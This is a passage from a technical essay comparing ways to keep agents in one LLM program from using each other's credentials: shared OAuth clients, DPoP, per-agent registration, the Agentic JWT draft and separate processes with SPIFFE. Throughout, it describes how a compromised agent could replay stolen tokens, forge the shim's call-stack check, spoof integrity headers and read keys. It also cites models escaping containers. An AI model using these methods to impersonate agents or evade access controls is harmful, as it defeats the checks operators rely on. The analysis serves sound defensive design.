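The program first generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it can show to anyone. When it requests a token, it sends a DPoP proof, a small JWT that contains the public key and is signed with the private key. The authorization server checks the signature and issues a token that contains a hash of the public key in a field called `jkt`. The server signs the token, so nobody can later replace the hash with that of another key without invalidating the signature.

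The program then creates a new proof for every request. For the change to `requirements.txt`, the proof might contain:

```json
{
  "jti": "7Qm2xV9-unique",
  "htm": "PUT",
  "htu": "https://api.github.com/repos/acme/shop/contents/requirements.txt",
  "iat": 1719571000,
  "ath": "<hash of the access token>"
}
```

The `htm` and `htu` fields give the request's method and address, `iat` gives the time the proof was created, and `jti` is an identifier that should be unique to the proof. The proof's header contains the public key. The resource server uses that key to verify the proof's signature, then checks that the method and address match the actual request and that the proof is recent. It also hashes the access token and the public key, and checks that the token's hash equals `ath` and the key's hash equals the token's `jkt`.

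Suppose an outsider finds the token in a public pull request. The outsider can generate another key pair and sign a well-formed proof with it, but the hash of the new public key will not equal `jkt`. If the outsider puts the program's public key in the header instead, the signature check fails, because only the program's private key can produce a matching signature. The resource server refuses the request in both cases.

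The result depends on the resource server making these checks. Fett and colleagues point out that a server unfamiliar with DPoP would probably accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token, because it ignores fields it doesn't recognize. A server that supports both bearer and DPoP tokens must reject a DPoP token that arrives without a proof.

### Why DPoP does not stop an agent in the same process

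A typical program would keep one DPoP key and let its network client sign each request. The classifier can send a request through that client, which adds the patcher's token and signs a correct proof. At attacker level 1, this requires only a general GitHub tool registered for all agents. At level 3, the classifier can call the signing function itself or read the private key from memory. The resource server receives a valid proof that is signed with the right key and matches the request.

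Fett and colleagues acknowledge that if an adversary can run code in the client's execution context, "the security of DPoP is no longer guaranteed". They mainly had web pages in mind, where an attacker may slip a malicious script into a page that also runs the legitimate client. They considered any defence at this level, apart from keeping the malicious code out, most likely infeasible, and left the threat outside DPoP's scope. A classifier at level 3 also runs in the client's execution context, as that script does.

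A developer can store the private key in a hardware module that never releases it. The classifier then cannot copy the key, but it can still request signatures from the module while the program is running. It might also have proofs signed in advance, with future timestamps, and send them to an outsider with the token. Because each proof contains the hash of a particular token, these proofs stop working when that token expires. A server can shorten this period further by requiring every proof to include a nonce, which is a recent, unpredictable value that the server supplied.

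Fett and colleagues describe another attack that works despite both precautions. The attacker replaces the program's cryptographic functions so that the program requests its next token with the attacker's key. The authorization server puts the hash of that key in the token, so the attacker can use the token from any machine, even after the program stops.

At level 2, DPoP's protection depends on what the classifier can read. A token in a log is useless without a proof. If the log also contains the proof, because somebody printed all the request's headers, the classifier may be able to send both again. DPoP does not cover a request's body, so the classifier could keep the method and address but write different contents to the file. A server can prevent this reuse by remembering each `jti` and rejecting repeats, although Fett and colleagues note that this is not always feasible when several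 machines serve the same address. Without that check, the proof works until the server rejects it as too old, preferably after seconds or minutes.

### What short lifetimes achieve

A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. If a thief takes a token as soon as the authorization server issues it and sends 5 requests a second, the thief can make 5 × 300 = 1,500 requests if the token lasts 300 seconds, or 5 × 3,600 = 18,000 if it lasts an hour. In an example by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, a token lasts 60 seconds, which would allow 300 requests.

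These figures apply to an outsider who gets only one token. A classifier that keeps taking each new token would use 12 five-minute tokens in an hour and could still send 18,000 requests, as many as with a single one-hour token. The shorter lifetime helps only after someone removes the classifier's access to the process, because its last token then expires within five minutes instead of an hour.

The number of requests can also be a poor measure of harm. An attacker may need only one request to merge a malicious change into the repository, and any usable token lifetime is long enough for that. Short lifetimes do more against an attacker who needs many requests, for instance to copy every private repository the company owns.

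### Logs that record only the client

Because all four agents share a client ID, the services they call cannot record which of them made a request. GitHub's log in the example would contain an entry such as this, whether the patcher or the classifier had replaced the file:

```text
10:36:40  client=patching-program  PUT  requirements.txt  200
```

An investigator who finds a malicious change can conclude that it came through the patching program. To identify the agent responsible, the investigator has to match the program's own records with GitHub's by time. Matching by time may work if the program makes a few requests an hour, but it works less well at 5 requests a second with agents running in parallel. The program's records are also less reliable after an attack, since an attacker at level 2 may be able to edit a log file and one at level 3 can make the program write false entries.

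Without attribution, an administrator who suspects the classifier can only cut off the whole client, which also stops the planner and the patcher. An alarm for unusual behaviour cannot distinguish the agents either. Merging a change is normal for the patcher and alarming for the classifier, but GitHub records both under the same client, which merges changes every day.

South raises the related concern that when an agent acts with a user's own credentials, the service cannot distinguish the agent from the person. Neither arrangement seems rare. According to figures that *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites from another source, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having an independent identity, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The figures do not show how many of the agents that share a key also share a process.

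### Registering each agent as its own client

OAuth treats the client as one party, so if a developer puts four agents with different rights into one client, OAuth gives all four the rights of that client. Lodderstedt and colleagues list the attackers that OAuth should protect against. These are people who run malicious websites, control the network, can read the messages of a login, or have acquired an access token. The last description would fit a classifier with a stolen token, but the list doesn't describe any attacker as part of the client. The same guidance warns that key-bound tokens lose their protection when an attacker gets both the token and the key, and gives corrupted client software as an example.

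On this view, the remedy is to register each agent that needs access as a separate client. South gives this view some support by treating an agent that calls outside services as a client application to which established OAuth practice applies. He also thinks existing OAuth works well when agents operate within one organization's systems and finish their work while the user waits.

In the patching program, the planner's registration would permit reading from GitHub, and the patcher's would permit writing to one repository. The classifier's registration would permit no access to GitHub, and the supervisor would need no registration because it calls no outside service. Each registered agent would have its own private key and request its own short-lived tokens. The developer could also configure each registration so that the authorization server rejects any token request without a DPoP proof.

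Registering each agent as its own client provides much of what a single client lacks. If the classifier requests `repo:write` in its own name, the authorization server refuses, and the classifier cannot tamper with that decision because the server makes it outside the process. GitHub's log shows `client=patcher` or `client=planner`. An administrator can cut off one agent and leave the others running. A token cache that labels its entries by client ID now keeps the planner's token separate from the patcher's. All of this uses existing standards, whereas Agentic JWT, which also gives each agent its own key, needs a new extension and servers that support it.

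Separate registrations require extra work because somebody has to create them, distribute the keys and replace them periodically. This is manageable for four fixed agents, but some programs create agents on demand, perhaps hundreds in a day. OAuth's Dynamic Client Registration protocol lets software register itself. MCP used it so that any client could connect to any server, and South criticizes this for producing a large number of anonymous clients. A company would have to control who may register an agent, or the new client IDs would reveal very little.

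The table shows what would happen if the classifier tried to change a file under each of three arrangements. These outcomes are inferred from the specifications and from how processes work, not from a test.

| Attacker level | One client, bearer token | One client, one DPoP key | One client and key per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeds through a shared GitHub tool | Succeeds, because the shared tool signs the request | Fails if the classifier's tools use only its own client |
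| 2 | Succeeds with a token from a log or file | Usually fails unless the classifier can also reach the key, a signing tool or the client's credentials | Usually fails unless the classifier can reach the patcher's key or credentials |
| 3 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds, and GitHub's log names the patcher |
| 4 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds, and GitHub's log names the patcher |

Separate registration makes the clearest difference at level 1, but only if the developer also connects each agent's tools to that agent's client. It doesn't help if the program still offers one GitHub tool that always uses the patcher's token. Even with the right connections, a message from the classifier might lead the patcher to make the change, and the request would then correctly carry the patcher's identity.

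At level 2, the outcome depends on where the operator keeps the agents' secrets. Suppose the program generates a new DPoP key for each agent in memory at startup and never writes the keys to a file. The classifier cannot find the patcher's key with a file tool. But the patcher also needs a credential to authenticate as a client, and the operator may have left every agent's client credentials in one .env file. The classifier could then read the file, authenticate to the authorization server as the patcher, generate its own key and receive a new token tied to that key. DPoP would not prevent this, because it lets the client choose the key and does not authenticate the client. For separate registrations to work at level 2, the developer has to protect the client credentials at least as carefully as the tokens.

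At level 3, separate registrations no longer prevent one agent from impersonating another. The classifier's code can read the patcher's key or call its signing function, so the authorization server and GitHub both receive valid proof that the request comes from the patcher. The logs now identify a specific agent, but it may be the wrong one, and an investigator who trusts the client ID could spend days examining an agent that did nothing. At level 4, the attacker can also replace the whole program. Narrow permissions still help at both levels, because no agent can write to a repository unless at least one agent in the program has permission to.

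The argument for existing standards is strong for agents that can only call tools, and reasonably strong for agents that can read shared files, if the operator stores credentials well. It fails for agents that run code inside the process. Proposals for a new kind of agent identity should be compared with this arrangement, not only with a program in which four agents share one bearer token.

### Proposals for naming the agent in a token

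Several drafts would give services a standard way to see which agent is acting, without necessarily requiring a separate client for each agent. Token exchange already has an `act` field, but authorization servers can fill it in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent actors across token types, to classify them, or to signal that a server supports the feature.

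McGuinness's draft, submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, proposes a common structure for `act`. An earlier version from March describes a `sub_profile` field that tells software what kind of actor it is dealing with. That version also specifies how key binding should apply to the actor presenting the token and to earlier actors. In the patching program, GitHub could then check that the current actor was the patcher and require a proof made with the patcher's key. With a bare `act` field, anyone holding the token can present it. Requiring the proof would stop a classifier that had copied the token, but not one that could also use the key.

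*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on jobs that pass through several actors. The present standard has no common rules for how servers should preserve, extend or check the list of earlier actors. The June draft defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. A verifiable chain would help an investigator establish that a job went from the supervisor to the patcher. It cannot record the classifier taking the patcher's token, because no handover takes place.

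Otsuka and colleagues reviewed OAuth and related standards in April 2026 and judged OAuth 2.0 a partial solution for agents. They found that it handles a single step of delegation well but does not support longer chains or map scopes to what an agent can do. They also reviewed AIMS, another IETF draft, which combines existing standards into a design for agent identity. It covers an agent's whole lifecycle, but its security sections were still unwritten. Workload identity was the most mature option they found for authentication, but it identifies a running process or container, so it cannot distinguish between the four agents, which share one.

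In an OpenID Foundation whitepaper, South calls for tokens that show an agent acting on behalf of a user while keeping the two distinct. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that one of the foundation's proposed mechanisms, in which a person approves requests through a separate channel, could keep up with autonomous agents. The patching program runs in the background with no user to ask, so distinguishing its agents from each other matters more than distinguishing them from a user.

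All of these proposals need a trustworthy way to identify which agent is requesting the token. The operating system can help if each agent has its own process. When agents share a process, the authorization server has to rely on code inside the client, and an agent at level 3 can alter or imitate that code.

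## The case for giving each agent its own identity and key inside the process

When agents share a process, the authorization server needs code inside that process to identify which agent is requesting a token. Agentic JWT uses a shim for this, a client library that identifies the calling agent, obtains a token in that agent's name and signs requests with that agent's key. The patching program can then keep its four agents in one process, where they exchange data directly in memory, while GitHub receives a separate identity for each.

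A language model can only produce text and choose tools, so a misled model cannot bypass the shim if every request to an outside service passes through it. Code running in the same process can. The value of giving each agent its own identity and key therefore depends heavily on whether a developer expects attacks through a misled model or through such code.

Goswami also wants a token to describe the task. His 2025 paper compares a scope to permission to enter a building, and an intent to a specific purpose inside it, such as a meeting in a particular room. The developer of a conventional program decides in advance what it will do with its access, but a model decides as it runs. He therefore calls the new token an intent token, which can name a step in a workflow that the authorization server has on record. The workflow step matters most when one agent persuades another to act, while the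 agent's identity and key are the important parts for preventing replay.

### Registering an agent

The developer registers the program as an OAuth client, then registers each agent under it. To register the patcher, the developer or a deployment script sends the authorization server the agent's ID, prompt, tools and configuration, along with a public key. The server computes a checksum from the agent's details and refuses the registration if it has already stored the same checksum. Otherwise it stores a record with the agent's ID, checksum, public key and a version number.

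The matching private key stays with the program. Goswami says in one place that the shim derives this key, and in another that each agent generates it or receives it from elsewhere. The difference affects security because whoever delivers a key usually has to store it first.

The patcher needs a new registration whenever the developer changes its prompt, tools or configuration. The server compares later requests only with the newest version, so during a gradual update, copies still running the old prompt would be unable to get tokens as soon as somebody registered the new version.

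### Computing the checksum

The checksum is a SHA-256 hash, which is always 64 hexadecimal characters long. Goswami describes the steps in the specification:

1. The shim collects the agent's ID, its prompt template, its tools and settings such as the model's name.
2. It removes blank lines and extra spaces from the prompt, so that trivial differences don't affect the result.
3. It ignores tool parameters that a framework adds for its own use. The same tool then gives the same result in different frameworks.
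4. It sorts the tools by name, writes everything as JSON with the fields in a fixed order, and hashes the text.

By default, the checksum covers only a tool's name, description and parameters. Somebody could therefore alter the patcher's file-editing function to also send the repository to an outside address without changing the checksum. A developer can mark a tool for a "deep" checksum, which includes the function's source code but ignores comments and layout. This would detect the alteration, but the developer would have to register the tool again after every change to the function's code. In the sample code, the deep checksum covers only the function's own source, so it would miss a change in a library that the function calls.

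The specification also gives two incompatible ways to write the JSON. Its rules require a standard format without spaces between fields, but its sample code uses Python's default format, which has spaces, and gives some fields different names. If the client followed the rules and the server followed the sample, they would compute different checksums for the same agent, and the server would reject every request. The mismatch would be easy to fix, but it suggests that few people have built independent versions and tested them against each other.

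### Finding the calling agent

When a tool is about to call GitHub, the shim has to establish which agent is using it. Goswami calls his method a bridge identifier. At startup, the shim computes each agent's checksum and links it to something in the program's code, such as the agent's class or one of its functions. When a tool later needs a token, the shim looks for the same class or function in the call stack, the list of functions that have started and not yet finished. In the patching program, the stack might look like this, with the newest call at the top:

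```text
shim.get_token
github.put_file
edit_manifest       (a tool)
Patcher.run         (bridge identifier for the patcher)
Supervisor.run      (bridge identifier for the supervisor)
```

The supervisor is also on the stack, because it uses the other agents as tools. The shim should choose the most recent agent, which is the patcher.

With this method, agents can share a tool without sharing credentials. Suppose all four agents have the same general GitHub tool, and an attacker tricks the classifier into calling it. The shim finds the classifier on the stack and requests a token in the classifier's name. If the authorization server doesn't allow the classifier to write to GitHub, the attack fails. With separate client registrations, the developer would have to make sure the tool used the right client for each agent. A library could choose between ordinary OAuth clients by the same method,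 though, so this benefit doesn't require a new kind of token.

The method can fail without an attacker. If the patcher hands a job to a background thread, the patcher's function is not on that thread's stack. Goswami considers the concept foolproof but accepts that some programming languages may need a different implementation from his, which is in Python.

The specification does not describe the bridge identifier. Its sample code calls `get_current_agent_spec()` without defining it, and Goswami lists details specific to agent frameworks as out of scope. Two programs could follow the specification and still identify their agents in very different ways, one of which might be unsafe.

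### Requesting an intent token

Once the shim has identified the patcher, it obtains the patcher's current checksum and sends it to the authorization server. The request uses a new OAuth grant type, `agent_checksum`. For the patching program, it might contain:

```json
{
  "grant_type": "agent_checksum",
  "agent_id": "patcher",
  "computed_checksum": "sha256:9c41...",
  "requested_scopes": ["repo:write"],
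  "audience": "api.github.com"
}
```

The shim must also show that the request comes from the patching program, for instance with an ordinary token the server issued to the client. The server checks the grant type, looks up the agent and compares the checksum with the newest one in its records. If the program has switched on workflow checks, which are off by default, the server also checks whether the agent may carry out the requested step. It then issues the token.

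Goswami does not require the server to compare the requested scopes with those the agent may have, and his agent record has no field for permitted scopes. He allows a server to restrict scopes and recommends suitable limits for workflow steps. But a server that made only the required checks could grant the classifier `repo:write` in its own name, so the classifier would not need to steal the patcher's token. An implementer has to add scope limits for each agent, which separate OAuth clients would already have.

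The patcher's intent token might have these main fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "patcher",
  "aud": "api.github.com",
  "iat": 1719570900,
  "exp": 1719571200,
  "scope": "repo:write",
  "cnf": {
    "jwk": { "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "<patcher's public key>" }
  },
  "agent_proof": { "agent_checksum": "sha256:9c41..." }
}
```

The `sub` field now identifies the agent rather than the whole application. The `cnf` (confirmation) field contains the patcher's public key, which the authorization server copies from its records.

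### The signed request and the failed replay

The shim signs the patcher's request with the patcher's private key before sending it. Goswami uses HTTP Message Signatures in his paper, a standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. (He cites it as RFC 9440, but its number is RFC 9421.) In the specification, he suggests mechanisms like DPoP instead. With HTTP Message Signatures, the request could look like this:

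```text
PUT /repos/acme/shop/contents/requirements.txt
Authorization: Bearer <patcher's intent token>
Content-Digest: sha-256=:<hash of the new contents>:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@target-uri" "authorization"
                 "content-digest");created=1719571000
Signature: sig1=:<signature made with the patcher's private key>:
```

Here the signature covers the method, the address, the token and a hash of the file's new contents. Goswami does not specify which parts the shim should sign. If the shim left out the hash, an agent that copied the whole request might be able to resend it with different contents.

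Suppose GitHub supports Agentic JWT and requires the signature. It makes the usual checks on the token, then verifies the signature on the request with the patcher's public key from `cnf`.

Now the classifier finds the patcher's token in a debug log and tries to replay it. If it sends no signature, GitHub refuses the request. If it signs with its own private key, verification fails because GitHub checks the signature against the patcher's public key. As with DPoP, the classifier cannot replace the public key in the token with its own. It can succeed only if it obtains the patcher's private key or gets the shim to sign for it.

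This protection depends on a check that Goswami leaves optional. The specification requires a `cnf` field in every intent token, but generating a key at registration and verifying the signature at the resource server are both optional. It recommends, but does not require, rejecting tokens that arrive without proof. It also gives the token the type "Bearer", so existing software will treat it as an ordinary bearer token, whereas a DPoP token has its own type.

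Goswami regards this compatibility as an advantage because a service that doesn't support Agentic JWT can ignore the new fields and accept the token as usual. The classifier's replay succeeds at such a service. The same contradictions appear in Goswami's first version, from December 2025, and the June 2026 revision seems to change little except the version number and dates.

### What the checksum can prove

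The checksum is not a secret. A JWT is normally signed but not encrypted, so anyone who has an intent token can read the checksum inside it, and anyone with the program's source code and settings can compute it. The authorization server also cannot inspect the agent directly. It only compares its record with a value that the client reports, so a request with the right value passes no matter what code is running.

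Goswami calls the checksum the primary security mechanism of the new grant type. He recommends precautions suited to a password, such as limiting guesses, but these achieve little because every token contains the checksum. He also relies on stronger defences, since an outsider who knows the checksum still needs the client's credentials, and an agent inside the process still has to deceive the bridge identifier.

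The checksum is more useful as a version number. If a developer changes the patcher's prompt and forgets to register the change, the next token request fails. An investigator can also use the checksum in a token to identify which registered version of the patcher made a request, provided the shim reported the checksum accurately.

If the company runs the patching program on two machines, both patchers have the same ID, prompt, tools and configuration, and therefore the same checksum, so the server refuses to register the second. The two copies then have to share one registration and one private key, and GitHub cannot tell them apart. The developer could give them the IDs `patcher-1` and `patcher-2`, which would change the checksums because the ID is part of the hash, but each copy would then need its own registration. A hostile copy of the patcher could also pass the server's check for duplicates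 by using a different ID.

Prompt injection doesn't change the checksum either. The checksum covers the prompt template, but an attacker's instructions arrive in the text that the program later inserts into the template's placeholders, or in a tool's result. Goswami acknowledges that legitimate insertions are hard to distinguish from injected instructions, and that he hasn't yet tested his solution across a range of real situations.

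### The twelve threats

Goswami lists twelve threats and the defences against each. The last column of this table, inferred from the specification and the paper, shows what the client process must report honestly or keep safe for each defence to work.

| Threat | Defences in the specification | What they need from the client process |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One agent poses as another | Agent checksum, shim integrity check | Honest checksums of the agent and the shim |
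| 2. Token replay | Key for each agent | A private key that other agents can't use |
| 3. A false shim replaces the real one | Agent checksum, shim integrity check | An honest checksum of the shim |
| 4. Changes to a running agent | Agent checksum, input validation | An honest checksum of the agent |
| 5. Prompt injection | Input validation | Reliable validation |
| 6. Tampering with workflow definitions | Workflow tracking, access control at the authorization server | Nothing, if administrators' credentials are kept elsewhere |
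| 7. A weak agent manipulates a strong one | Scope binding, delegation checks, workflow tracking | An honest list of delegating agents and finished steps |
| 8. Skipped workflow steps | Workflow tracking, authorization of each step | An honest list of finished steps |
| 9. Requests for excessive scopes | Delegation checks, workflow tracking | An honest list of delegating agents and finished steps |
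| 10. No proof of whose intent led to an action | Intent hash, authorization of each step | An honest statement of the workflow and step |
| 11. Forged delegation chains | Key for each agent, intent hash | A safe private key and an honest list of delegating agents |
| 12. Exposure of prompts and tools | Agent checksum, shim integrity check | Nothing for the token, which contains only a hash |

Most of these defences depend on information from the process they are supposed to control. When workflow checks are on, for example, the token request lists the steps the program has completed, including any human approval. Goswami lists tracking by the authorization server as a defence, but his validation procedure reads the completed steps from the request. Code that can write its own token request could therefore include an approval that nobody gave, unless the server keeps an independent record.

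The specification refers to twelve defences but describes only ten. The bridge identifier is missing, although Goswami offered it in the paper as a defence against the first and seventh threats.

### Reported results and current standing

Goswami tested Agentic JWT by repeating his baseline scenarios with intent tokens instead of ordinary ones. GitHub doesn't support the protocol, so a proxy acted as the resource server and communicated with GitHub and osv.dev. He reports that the system stopped the threats, for instance by refusing to issue a token or carry out a request.

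The paper claims that the prototype blocked 100% of threat requests, but it does not give the number of requests or explain how Goswami carried out each attack. It also does not state whether the classifier ever ran code inside the process to take the patcher's key, which would be the most demanding test of a design in which the two agents share memory. The June 2026 specification still cites the 2025 paper for experimental validation, not the promised journal paper.

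Ordinary tokens are also a weak baseline. Using four separate OAuth clients, each with its own DPoP key, would probably block many of the same requests. A test against that setup would show how much the checksum and the shim add.

Goswami gives three figures for the time that Agentic JWT adds. The paper's abstract describes the overhead as "sub-millisecond", and its list of contributions gives less than 2 milliseconds for the shim and an optional hardware check. The specification gives about 4.3% of the time needed to issue an ordinary OAuth token. These figures could be consistent, since 4.3% is 0.86 milliseconds if issuing a token normally takes 20 milliseconds, and 1.72 if it takes 40. Goswami doesn't report the normal time, so readers can't check. Any of these delays would be small compared with a call to a language model, which often takes seconds.

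Short-lived tokens also mean more token requests. The shim can reduce these by caching tokens, but it must store each token under its agent's identity, or the cache can again return the wrong agent's token.

Agentic JWT is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard. The status page for the first version of Goswami's specification lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream. Its intended status is "informational", so it would not become an internet standard even if it were published in that form. To benefit fully, a company would need its own program, its authorization server and every service its agents call to support Agentic JWT.

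A pending US patent application, filed in August 2025, covers the design. *Abhishek Goswami's Statement about IPR related to draft-goswami-agentic-jwt* (Goswami, 2026) offers everyone who implements the specification a royalty-free licence to any patent claims they would need, which lowers one barrier to adoption.

### What survives at each attacker level

At level 1, Agentic JWT can work well. If a misled classifier calls the shared GitHub tool, it gets only a token in its own name. If the classifier obtains the patcher's token and copies it into a public pull request, an outsider cannot use the token without the private key. These protections depend on scope limits for each agent and a resource server that requires the signature, both of which the specification leaves optional. The classifier can still write a false finding that leads the patcher to make a harmful change itself.

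At level 2, Agentic JWT improves on DPoP in one respect. With DPoP, a classifier that finds the client's credentials in a settings file can request a new token and bind it to its own key. With Agentic JWT, the classifier could use those credentials and the patcher's checksum to request a token as the patcher, but the server would put the patcher's registered public key in the token, and the classifier could not sign with the matching private key.

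This improvement makes the private key harder to store safely. The key has to match the registration, so it must persist across program restarts. If the operator saves it in the .env file, a classifier with a file tool can read it. The program could instead generate a new key at each start, but it would then need a credential to register that key.

A classifier that found the registration credential could register a new version of the patcher, with a slightly different prompt and its own public key. The real patcher's checksum would then be out of date and its token requests would fail, so somebody would probably notice. The specification also calls for a new checksum with each new registration, so there is no clear way to replace the key of an unchanged agent. It is probably best to register agents from the deployment system, as Goswami suggests, and keep private keys in a store the agents'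 tools cannot reach.

At level 3, the separation between agents fails. Goswami classifies the client application as untrusted and the shim as trusted, although both occupy the same memory. He says that "Agents cannot impersonate other agents within the same process space", because the shim inspects what he calls an "unforgeable execution context". An agent that can run code in the process can forge that context. The classifier's code can call one of the patcher's functions with arguments of its choice, so that the patcher is on the stack when the shim inspects it. It can also replace the shim's detection function with one that always returns `patcher`, or read the patcher's private key and bypass the shim. GitHub then receives a valid token and a valid signature, and records the request in its log as the patcher's.

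The shim's integrity check does not prevent this. The shim sends its own checksum in the `X-Shim-Checksum` header, and a server compares it with the checksum of the official release. An altered shim can send the official value instead, which the authorization server in Goswami's design shares with resource servers at a standard web address.

A stolen private key can be useful for much longer than a stolen token, because the token expires after five minutes but the key remains valid until somebody changes the registration. An attacker who also copied the client's credentials and the checksum could keep requesting and using tokens from another machine. As with DPoP, a hardware module could stop an attacker from copying the key but not from misusing it inside the process. Narrow permissions still limit the damage.

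An attacker at level 4 can do all of this from outside the program. The attacker can read the keys from memory or replace the program and its shim with altered copies.

### What attestation of the process would add

Goswami mentions an optional defence for stricter environments that uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read. The hardware can also sign a statement of which code it loaded, which is called attestation. The authorization server could require this statement before issuing any tokens. The paper does not set out the steps for this option, and the specification does not include it.

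Attestation would help most at level 4. The signed statement contains a hash of the loaded code, known as a measurement. If an attacker replaced the program or the shim before launch, the measurement would change and the authorization server could refuse to issue tokens. An attacker with the administrator's account could not ordinarily read the private keys from memory, although attacks on the hardware might work. The server would also no longer have to trust the shim's report about itself, as long as the measurement covered the shim.

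Attestation would change much less at level 3. A measurement usually describes the code that the hardware loaded at the start, but a Python program can load and run more code later. If the classifier has a tool that executes Python inside the process, that code runs within the approved program and the measurement stays the same. All four agents share the protected memory, so the hardware stops the operating system from accessing the patcher's key but doesn't stop the classifier.

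Goswami claims that the shim and the hardware option can "detect in-process impersonation", but he reports only how much time they take. He doesn't report a test in which either one detected a classifier using the patcher's key. The hardware could keep the two agents apart only if each ran in its own protected environment, with its own memory and measurement.

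## The case for giving each agent its own process

Code that runs inside the patching program can forge the evidence that Agentic JWT's shim relies on, because it shares memory with the shim. An operating system can separate programs more reliably, since its kernel (the core that controls memory, files and devices) enforces the boundaries between processes from outside them. It doesn't separate functions within a process. When code opens a file, the kernel checks which account the process runs under, not which function made the request. On this view, the process is the smallest unit that an operating system reliably protects, so agents that must not share credentials need separate processes.

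*Quine* (Ke, 2026) presents a runtime in which every agent is an ordinary process. Ke argues that agent frameworks rebuild in application code what operating systems have long provided, such as keeping one component's crash from damaging another. According to Ke, agents in LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI typically share one process. Coding agents such as OpenHands and SWE-agent run their tools in a sandbox, which protects the machine from the tools but does not separate agents from one another. The agents are usually threads or similar tasks inside one controlling process.

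Ke showed that the design works. In one run, an agent with 1,000 files to search created a tree of 36 sessions on three levels. Ke did not test whether the design protects credentials.

### What separation requires

A new process can inherit secrets from its parent. On Linux, a program traditionally creates a process by forking, which gives the child a copy of the parent's memory. If the supervisor holds the patcher's token when it forks the classifier, the classifier starts with a copy of the token. Python's standard `multiprocessing` module forked by default on Linux until version 3.14.

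The supervisor can instead load a fresh program into the new process, which clears its memory but not its environment variables. In Quine, as Ke describes it, each child inherits its own copy of its parent's variables, so it can read every key in them but cannot change the parent's copy. Open files and network connections can also pass to a child. The supervisor should therefore give each agent only the variables it needs and close any files or connections it doesn't need. It also shouldn't put a token on the command line, where other accounts on the machine can often read it.

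Separate memory protects less when both processes run under one account. In the traditional Linux configuration, any process can read the memory of another under the same account, as a debugger does. Ubuntu and some other systems let a process inspect only its own descendants, so the classifier cannot inspect the patcher, but a supervisor that started both still can. Even with this restriction, other processes under the account can usually read the environment variables a process started with through the `/proc` directory.

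Each agent therefore needs its own account as well as its own process. Only the patcher's account should be able to read the patcher's key file, and no agent should have administrator rights. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) compares ways to isolate coding agents on Linux and notes that unrestricted administrator rights defeat account-based separation.

A container adds a private view of files, processes and usually the network, but all containers on a machine use the same kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, points out that a kernel bug therefore affects every container. The software that starts containers can also have flaws. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a 2024 flaw in runc, a widely used container runtime, that let a crafted container reach the host's files. The runc developers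 have since fixed the flaw. Rashidi also cites SandboxEscapeBench, in which researchers deliberately introduced known container weaknesses and found that capable models could locate and exploit them. An agent that escapes this way may go from level 3 to level 4.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker must also break the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A microVM is a small virtual machine with few simulated devices, which makes it faster to start and leaves less code to attack.

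| Boundary | What it separates | What the agents still share |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Memory | Files, and often the ability to inspect one another |
| Process and account | Memory and private files | The kernel, and files that every account may read |
| Container | Memory, files and the list of processes | The kernel |
| Virtual machine | All of these and the kernel | The hardware and the hypervisor |

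A boundary protects agents from each other only if it separates them. Nagashima gives coding agents full control of a virtual machine and recommends one or more machines for each project. He assumes an attacker may take over everything inside the machine, including access tokens. Deleting the machine does not revoke a stolen token, so he also recommends narrowly scoped, short-lived credentials.

Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) report in *Tide* that cloud platforms now run each agent task in its own microVM, mainly because one physical machine serves many customers. In their system, a parent agent and its subagents share one region of memory. A company that runs the patching program on such a cloud platform may be well protected from other customers while its classifier and patcher still share a process.

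### Workload identity

Separate processes still need a safe way to obtain their first credential. If the operator stores each agent's client secret in a file, someone has to distribute and protect those files. Workload identity avoids this by giving a running process a credential based on facts the operating system can check. SPIFFE is a set of standards for such identities, and SPIRE is a widely used implementation.

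The patcher could get its identity from SPIRE as follows:

1. The operator registers a rule that a process under the account `patcher` on a particular machine has the identity `spiffe://example.com/patcher`.
2. A SPIRE service on that machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on, for instance with a statement signed by the cloud provider.
3. The patcher connects to the local service and asks for its identity. It doesn't send a password.
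4. The service asks the kernel which process is at the other end of the connection. It looks up facts such as the process's account, program file and container.
5. If these match the rule, the patcher receives a short-lived identity document, either a certificate with a private key or a JWT.

SPIRE calls this check attestation. Unlike the hardware attestation described earlier, it usually relies on accurate information from the machine's kernel. The classifier cannot obtain the patcher's identity by requesting it, because the kernel reports the account the classifier runs under.

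The patcher can then present its document to an authorization server that accepts SPIFFE identities, instead of a client secret that the classifier might find in a settings file.

Two agents in one process get the same result from every check in step 4. If the operator registers one identity for the process, both agents receive it. If the operator registers separate identities for the planner and the patcher, and the process matches both rules, SPIRE gives the process both documents and either agent can use either one.

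Separate Python processes can have the same problem if a rule checks only the program file. For a Python script, that file is normally the Python interpreter, so the rule would match all four agents. Rules based on accounts or containers can distinguish them.

The IETF's WIMSE working group is developing ways for workloads to prove their identities across systems, including tokens bound to a key. Otsuka and colleagues judge WIMSE and SPIFFE ready for production, but only for identity, since neither defines what a workload may do. They also note that workload identity authenticates a container and not its content, so a patcher that an attacker has misled still receives the same identity document.

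In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) objects that SPIRE needs dedicated infrastructure and issues certificates too slowly for short-lived agents. He proposes a competing protocol but concedes that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees for long-running services in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. He names Uber, Stripe and Netflix as SPIFFE users. The delay hardly matters for four agents that run all day, but it could matter for a program that creates hundreds of agents that each run for a few seconds.

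*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) raises a different objection, that a process's identity is static while an agent's goal, model and skills can change as it runs. The paper proposes adding these properties to the agent's identity. Each agent would still run in its own container or pod (Kubernetes' unit of one or more containers), so the extra information would supplement process separation.

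### Why Java, Python and Chrome moved the boundary outside

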